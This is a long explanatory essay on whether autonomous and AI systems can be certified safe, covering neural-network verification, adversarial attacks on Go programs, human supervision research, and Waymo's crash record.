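*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The people who proposed the problems chose them to suit such tools, so the percentage is not a success rate for networks in general. The table gives the winner's results on four sets of problems.

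| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and output a turn advisory. Because the inputs are physical quantities, the properties to be proved can describe whole regions of flight instead of small changes to one picture. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days and others never finished. Three of the tools now settle each of the 186 within about two minutes.

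A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The winner proved every property of a classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain more complicated operations, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had already removed the easy cases.

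The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to driving. The three networks recognised between 82% and 96% of the German signs in ordinary tests, but no tool proved any robustness property for them. In 36 of the 45 problems, the winning tool found a small change that altered the label.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they give up accuracy. The competition included classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 84% of the photographs correctly, and the winning tool certified 66%. The equivalent network for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% correctly, and the tool certified 35%.

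Eight of the 13 tools also returned at least one wrong or unsupported verdict. The tool in fourth place returned 94, and the winner returned one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner, although it had given ten wrong answers on other problems. The rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, so nobody knows whether the additional proofs are sound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that others can check, which a certifier would also need.

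Rounding causes further trouble because many tools reason about exact numbers, while a chip rounds at every step. The totals imply that on at least one of 50 cruise-control problems, the winner claimed a proof where two other tools claimed a counterexample. All three received full marks, which the rules allow when the counterexample comes within 0.0001 of violating the property. A car maker can avoid such disputes by requiring a margin wider than the rounding error.

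Language models are even harder to certify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens, and a checker that uses only the model's inputs and outputs may have to try them all. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the internals of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to certify attention, the mechanism that weighs one token against another, in single layers. Its guarantees hold near a handful of sample inputs and don't cover the text the model produces.

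### "Pedestrian" and "safe driving"

Even if tools could prove robustness for any camera network, the proof would cover only small changes, of at most ε, to particular photographs. It would not cover the same pedestrian from another angle, in a raincoat or half hidden by a van, because those pictures differ from the original by far more than ε. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that robustness at individual points is not evidence that the whole system is robust.

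The important property to prove is that the network detects every pedestrian. That requires defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to do. "A person on foot" leaves out a wheelchair user and someone lying in the road, and any definition has to exclude a person on a poster. A collection of labelled photographs only gives examples, so a proof based on it would not cover other pictures. Engineers use learned components for vision because they cannot write such definitions, which also leaves them without a specification to prove the components against.

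"Safe driving" has a similar problem. "Never collide" is too strict, because another driver can hit a parked car. "Never cause a collision" requires a definition of "cause". A car that stays still may satisfy both rules, but one that stops on a motorway may cause a collision.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that it may be inherently impossible to verify some vision algorithms against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, but they think engineers can formulate properties for other learned components, such as planners. A planner receives positions and speeds, which have exact definitions. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner who worked on many avionics projects, made a compatible proposal. He wanted designs that combine learned components with conventional, model-based ones, because no technique could assure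 the learned components alone.

### Proofs about a model of the world

A planner's proof needs a model of how the world behaves. Consider a car that follows another at the same speed v. The car in front can brake at a rate of at most B, the car behind reacts after a time ρ and then brakes at a rate of at least b, and b is smaller than B. The car behind will not hit the one in front if the gap is at least

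vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the necessary gap is 34 metres. If a wet road reduces b to 4, the necessary gap is 71 metres. A controller that keeps a gap of 40 metres is provably safe under the first assumptions but may crash on the wet road, even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues built a general scheme around such assumptions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer supplies a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or bounds the probability that it does not. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites the scheme for the option of checking a system over a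 limited period and repeating the check later, which avoids any claim about an unlimited future.

Small versions of this already work. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned a controller for a quadrotor drone, with a small neural network modeling the physics of flight. The winner proved 68 of the 80 stability properties and refuted the other 12. Another set concerned a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Nobody can define every possible view of a taxiway, so the designers trained an image generator to produce the view given the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. They then combined the generator and controller into one network with those four inputs. Several tools settled all 60 questions about whether the steering stayed within set bounds.

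This is an ingenious way around the specification problem, but it moves the problem into the generator, because the proofs cover only the views that the generator can draw. If it never learned to draw snow or a fuel truck, a proof about the steering covers neither. *The Ineliminable Anchor* examines what evidence connects the specification and the model to the owners' intentions and the conditions of use in formal verification generally. That evidence has to come from observation, since a proof inside the model cannot show that the model is right.

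The developer must still test the proof's assumptions. If a system is provably safe whenever its assumptions hold, it can have an accident only when one of them fails. To claim fewer than one accident in a billion hours on that basis alone, the developer must show that the assumptions fail less often than that, which takes as much observation as testing the whole system would. But ordinary cars with human drivers can collect some of the data, such as how hard other vehicles brake, and these data, unlike test miles, remain useful after a software update. They can still go out of date, for instance if people learn that automated cars always give way and start to cut in front of them.

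Other automated systems are harder to model. Two aircraft might each be proved to avoid any aircraft that holds its course. If they meet and both turn towards the same side, neither proof applies, because neither aircraft held its course. Franco and Gershenson prove that software agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in a group. A proof for a fleet therefore has to model the vehicles together, which makes the calculation much larger.

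Defenders of world models can answer part of this well, because a model need not be accurate as long as it errs towards caution. Engineers can assume worse tyres in a braking model than any car on the road has, and a runtime monitor can measure the grip and slow the car when the assumption looks doubtful. But caution reduces performance. If the model allows for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at any moment, a car that provably stops in time has to crawl past every occupied pavement. A shuttle on a fenced track can operate under such assumptions, but a taxi that has to keep up with city traffic needs less cautious ones, along with evidence that people behave as assumed.

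## Experiments on learned components and on the people who supervise them

Experiments can test the learned components that formal proofs leave out, because a tester can recognise a missed pedestrian without being able to define "pedestrian" in pixels. They can also test the people whom developers rely on to catch the software's mistakes. In both cases, the results depend heavily on the situations the experimenters choose.

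### Go programs that lose to a weak opponent

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Computers have played it better than any human for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned to beat that opponent rather than to play Go well in general. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to its parameters.

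The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (simulating possible continuations before each move). It won by creating positions in which KataGo passed too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The rule stopped this attack completely, as a runtime monitor can when someone can state the failure exactly.

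They repeated the training against the corrected program and found another weakness. The new adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

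A conventional test would probably have missed this weakness. If KataGo had won 3,000 games in a row against professionals, a tester could use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that it loses fewer than one in 1,000 such games. That claim could be true even though KataGo loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first, already used by KataGo's developer, was to start some of the program's practice games from positions typical of the ring attack. The second was to run nine rounds of training in which the program and an adversary each learned to beat the other. The third was to build a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original network's design caused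 the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attack positions | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
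| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds the program beat all the earlier adversaries, and the elongated-ring attack almost stopped working when the program searched more deeply. But an adversary trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program still won 42% of games at the deepest search setting. Humans find all these rings easy to handle, so the difficulty of Go does not explain the failures.

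Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a robust Go program, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce one. Learning to defend against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Of the four senses of "cannot be certified", the one that applies here is a missing method. The lack of a method matters most where somebody is looking for weaknesses, as an enemy does with a weapon. The Go results are less direct evidence about driving, where hazards such as fog and rain aren't chosen to exploit a car's weaknesses.

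### Averages depend on how people use the system

Some specialists think the worst case is the wrong thing to measure for uses without an opponent. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that robustness to every possible change is neither necessary nor realistic, because all practical uses accept some risk. They propose estimating the probability that a component misclassifies a random input from actual use. An assessor divides the possible inputs into small regions and estimates how often the system will receive inputs from each region and how often it will fail on them. The assessor then multiplies these two figures for each region and adds the results to get the overall failure probability.

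A system's operational profile is how often it meets each kind of input. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at night. A commuter service with 10% of its encounters at night would miss 0.19% of pedestrians, while a late taxi service with 80% at night would miss 0.82%. If the target were at most 0.5%, the same software would meet it in the commuter service but not in the taxi service. An adversary playing Go against a program changes the profile deliberately by steering every game into positions where the program fails.

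This approach suits certification, but the assessor still needs a failure rate for every region that contributes much to the total, including those with little test data.

### Driving software in unfamiliar conditions

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured how much worse detectors perform outside their training conditions. They trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them without further training on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors' scores reflect both missed objects and false detections, and an object counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. Scores fell by up to 62.9% at night. DETR, a transformer-based detector, averaged only 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions.

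Different streets or cameras, rather than the weather, may account for some of that fall. The clear images and the bad-weather images come from different collections, and the researchers did not test the detectors on clear images from the bad-weather collection. Buses had the largest losses, but the test contained only 57 buses at night and 23 in fog. A car maker would also train its detectors on bad weather. The study is still useful evidence about narrow operational design domains. A car approved only for clear days must detect when those conditions no longer apply, and a detector that performs poorly in the dark may not supply that warning.

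Other researchers have changed one aspect of the scene at a time. *The Constant Eye* (2026) used an image generator to alter a scene's appearance while keeping the road layout almost the same. Driving models that plan a path directly from camera images proved fragile under these changes. Training on more kinds of scenes helped, but the models still had trouble with kinds absent from the training data. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) changed the behaviour of other traffic. Two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, did markedly worse when simulated vehicles created dangerous situations than in steady traffic.

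Most such tests use recordings or simulations. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared tests on recordings with tests on a real car, a Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street with a 30 km/h limit. They prepared 72 artificial disturbances of the camera images and lidar data, such as rain, glare, noise and missing points, and applied them first to recorded data, then on the car's own computers, and finally to live sensor data while the car drove itself. Some disturbances that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions in live driving, while others that looked severe had little effect.

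When steering software is tested on recorded images, its errors do not affect the next image, but on the road they move the car and change what the camera records. At 30 km/h, a constant heading error of two degrees takes a car about 1.5 metres sideways in five seconds. Errors of the same average size that alternate between left and right may cancel out, but the average error on recorded images would be the same in both cases.

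The live test was also limited because detailed physical models of weather took too long to compute, so the researchers used simpler ones for lidar. In their model of fog, the chance of keeping a measured point falls exponentially with distance, so if half the points remain at 50 metres, a quarter remain at 100. Real fog may behave differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that additional training on disturbed images made their camera-based model more robust to rain and glare without making it worse in normal conditions, so at least some of the weakness can be fixed.

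### A test score of 99.5% that falls short of 98%

Even a high score on a very large test may not be enough to show that a component meets its safety target. Suppose a component must detect at least 98% of relevant objects (its recall), and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. If the tests are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.4% to 99.6%, well above the target. But some labels in the test data may be wrong, and the data may not represent actual use. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, propose using subjective logic to judge how much confidence to place in such evidence.

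Subjective logic divides an assessor's opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a version in which r successes and s failures give a belief of r/(r + s + 2) and a disbelief of s/(r + s + 2), and the remainder is uncertainty. If the assessor has limited trust in the data, the method multiplies belief and disbelief by that trust and adds the remainder to the uncertainty. The final estimate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

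If the assessor's trust in the labels and data is 98.5%, these rules lower the estimate in the example from 99.5% to 98.76%. Uncertainty would then be about 1.5%, the same as after a fully trusted test of only about 130 cases. The lower confidence bound would be about 96%, below the 98% target. Collecting more data of the same quality would barely help, because even a perfect score on an unlimited number of cases would give a lower bound of about 97%. The developer would do better to check the labels and find out which conditions the data leaves out.

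The size of this penalty is debatable. If 98.5% trust means that 1.5% of the test cases are worthless, counting them all as misses still leaves a recall of 98.0%, just above the target. The method's lower bound is stricter than that. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further experiments must establish how well the discounted figures capture the real statistical uncertainty.

Their test used a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. To allow for the small sample and errors in the network's confidence scores, they recommended assuming a recall of at most 94%. When 10% of the listed combinations of weather, light and road surface were absent from the data, the lower bound was about 70%. There is therefore good support for adjusting the measured recall downward, but the exact size of the adjustment is uncertain.

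### Handing control back to a driver

A developer who cannot show that the software alone meets the target may add a person to catch its failures. Researchers have studied drivers who must watch the road throughout and drivers of Level 3 cars, who take over only on request.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator on a motorway at 70 miles per hour. The car asked them to take control when there was no emergency, sometimes while they were reading. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds without the reading task and about 6 seconds with it. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, the slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres before taking control. Some drivers may have taken their time because nothing dangerous was happening, but a carmaker that sets a fixed warning time has to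 allow for the slowest drivers.

A driver's fast reaction is weak evidence of a safe takeover from automation. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning intervened after about two seconds rather than three, but their decisions and manoeuvres were worse. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They also found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, and that they took longer when using a handheld device.

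People supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some still expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

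That figure suggests how much safety a supervisor can add. If the driver misses 28% of the software's dangerous failures, supervision cuts the accident rate by a factor of about 3.6. Software that fails once in 10,000 hours would then cause an accident about once in 36,000 hours. To reach one accident in 10 million hours, the driver could miss no more than one failure in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3,000 staged failures with no misses. It would probably also take 3,000 drivers, because someone who has experienced one staged failure will be watching for the next.

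The calculation also assumes that the driver's chance of missing a failure doesn't depend on its cause. Low sun can blind a camera and a driver at the same time, just as rain can affect two kinds of sensor. A safety case that counts a person as an independent backup needs evidence about such common causes.

### Rare failures and vigilance

As software improves and fails less often, its supervisor becomes worse at noticing the failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated part of this effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*. Participants steered a moving target and managed fuel on a computer while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when it was consistently reliable, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly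 all the failures, so the complacency came from sharing attention among several tasks.

People who are actively searching also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

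Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence, offers one explanation. Suppose failures have a prior probability of p, and a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. An observer should then intervene only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely under a failure as under normal operation. When p is one half, any evidence in favour of a failure is enough, but when p is one in 100, the evidence has to be at least 99 times as likely under a failure. A person who ignores a faint sign of trouble may therefore be responding sensibly to long experience of failures being rare. Training can counter this by stressing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it also leads to more needless interventions.

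Better software can still reduce accidents overall. In the luggage experiment, undetected tools fell by a factor of about 12, from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%, when tools became 50 times rarer. But a developer can't assume that a supervisor tested with an early version that fails often will perform as well with a later one that rarely fails.

### More automation, worse recovery

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance while the automation worked, but when it failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. These problems were worst when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For example, a smoke alarm on a ship leaves the sailor to decide what to do. If the ship also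 chooses the response, the sailor gets little practice in choosing one and may not know the situation well enough to take over.

Researchers dispute whether this trade-off applies to experienced professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that they did not find it among trained nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not tested it properly. Certifiers therefore have no general figure for trained operators, so a developer who relies on such operators needs evidence from them using the system being certified.

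Even realistic simulators differ from real use in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants know they are in a study and expect something to happen, so they are probably more alert than a driver who has used the same system for a year without trouble. They also know that a crash will not hurt them. But many are new to the equipment, and their takeovers could improve with experience.

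Researchers can stage only failures they have thought of, and they choose how often those failures occur. They therefore have to combine a laboratory success rate with the frequency and mix of failures in actual use, which they can learn only from operation. Small samples also limit the conclusions. If all 26 drivers in a simulator take over safely, the true proportion who would fail could still be as high as 11%.

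### Where supervision helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and suggests that the results of combining people with AI depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. On average, combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to fall short on decisions, while the results for creating content, such as text, were more favourable.

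Combining people with an AI usually gave better results than people alone when the people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A plausible reason is that people who are good at the task can tell when to accept the AI's answer, while others overrule it at the wrong times.

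This is a problem for autonomous systems because developers often justify them by saying they outperform people, and a supervisor who is worse at the task may overrule correct decisions. But most of these experiments measured average performance, while certification is about rare, dangerous failures, so a supervisor who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if they prevent a few catastrophes.

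Breast cancer screening provides good evidence from actual operations, rather than from simulators or volunteers doing mock tasks. The Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists usually read each X-ray. With AI support, software scored the images, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. This arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The higher detection rate doesn't by itself show that fewer women die.

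Supervision is easier for a radiologist than for someone supervising a moving car, because the radiologist has time to think, examines every case, can judge the image without the software and makes the final decision. Other tasks with these features, such as checking a proposed maintenance plan or approving an inspection robot's next move while it waits, are good candidates for supervision. Designers can often arrange this for a system with a safe state, because it can stop until the person answers. In a motorway emergency the supervisor has only seconds to respond, and the same may be true on the burning warship.

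Supervisors also need to keep their own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes will have to schedule regular work without it.

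## What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no supervisor on board can catch the software's mistakes. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Those miles are the largest test so far of the claim that nobody can show an autonomous system to be safe. The record is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on similar streets, but it doesn't yet show whether they kill fewer.

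### Injuries

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, used those reports to compare crash rates over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo now applies the same method to its running total of driverless miles.

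Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes of a given severity by its miles. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It then weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

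The table compares the number of Waymo crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rates.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
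| An airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Crashes between vehicles at junctions account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes, more than any other crash type. Waymo had 15 of these injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, at 88 instead of 169. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

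The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, checked the comparison by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. Of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024, they judged that 159 met or might have met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

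Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, but the interval for that figure runs from 65% less to 3% more, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million that the rule of three requires, but that figure assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because human crash figures include such cases too. Allowing for one death raises the requirement to about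 435 million miles.

The 275-million figure is also a poor match for a taxi fleet. It is based on deaths, each counted once however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Counted the second way, human drivers on the streets Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's total distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be 1.7%, and the chance of at most two would be 6%. A single crash could therefore determine whether the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

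The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since speeding, drunk driving and distraction contribute to both injuries and deaths. But a rare software fault at high speed could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries.

### Testing the comparison

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark even when the benchmark is changed, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark used. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

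The weighting by district matters more, at least in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than half of the difference. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two sources agree almost exactly once the correction is removed, so the rest of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its taxis drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on the company's own model. With the broader average, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 76% instead of 90%.

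It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". Waymo argued in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy. It has since tested its software in simulation against a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Nobody knows how many miles real drivers cover while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in that state. The record therefore can't show whether Waymo meets Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

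Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human-driven fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly measure the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data weaken this objection considerably. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles that Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

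Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across all American operators, injuries occurred in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes but 66% of comparable human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply because counting airbag crashes removes most of the advantage of having nobody inside.

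Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures by speed limit, researchers can't tell how much this difference matters. None of the cities has much snow, and the results do not apply to freeways or to places with hard winters.

Waymo also changed its software many times during the count, so strictly the 271.3 million miles belong to many different systems. But the total is weighted towards recent versions, because Waymo drove roughly 100 million of those miles in the first half of 2026. Human drivers would have had nearly 400 injury crashes over those 100 million miles, so Waymo could now test a half-year separately for injuries, but still not for deaths. The cars can also contact a person in a remote centre for help in unusual situations, so the record covers the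 software and that support together.

Independent researchers can repeat all these calculations because Waymo publishes the data, but they still rely on the company's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes the contact data indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way, apparently because it followed the operators' framing. The descriptions also often left out police involvement that the coded fields recorded. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, but people can't recover a fact that the operator omitted. These weaknesses matter more for minor crashes than for those with serious injuries, which Waymo checks against police reports.

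Jang's own results do not depend on mileage, because they compare the mix of crash types. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. These results fit Waymo's large reductions in both kinds of crash, but they cannot show how often the cars crash overall.

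### Tesla's missing miles and Cruise's withdrawal

Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. It also plans to introduce the Cybercab, a vehicle without conventional controls. Tesla reports crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. Ten crashes serious enough to involve the police would be a good record over 10 million miles and a terrible one over 100,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash. Miles driven with an employee on board would also need to be counted separately, because that person may prevent crashes.

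Jang's comparison of crash types could in principle include Tesla, but it only covers crashes up to 2024. Tesla's driverless service is therefore "not shown to be safe", but there is also no basis for calling it unsafe.

Estimates for the whole industry have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that American automated vehicles had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while their mileage grew by a factor of 3.3. It had to estimate the industry's mileage by scaling up Waymo's, using two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%. In June 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many trivial crashes, so the new rule may explain part of the fall.

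Cruise's experience shows that Waymo's good record can't stand in for the missing ones. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them and then dragged them as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state after a collision, but the software did not recognise that someone was under the car. Cruise stopped all driverless operation that month, and the programme never recovered.

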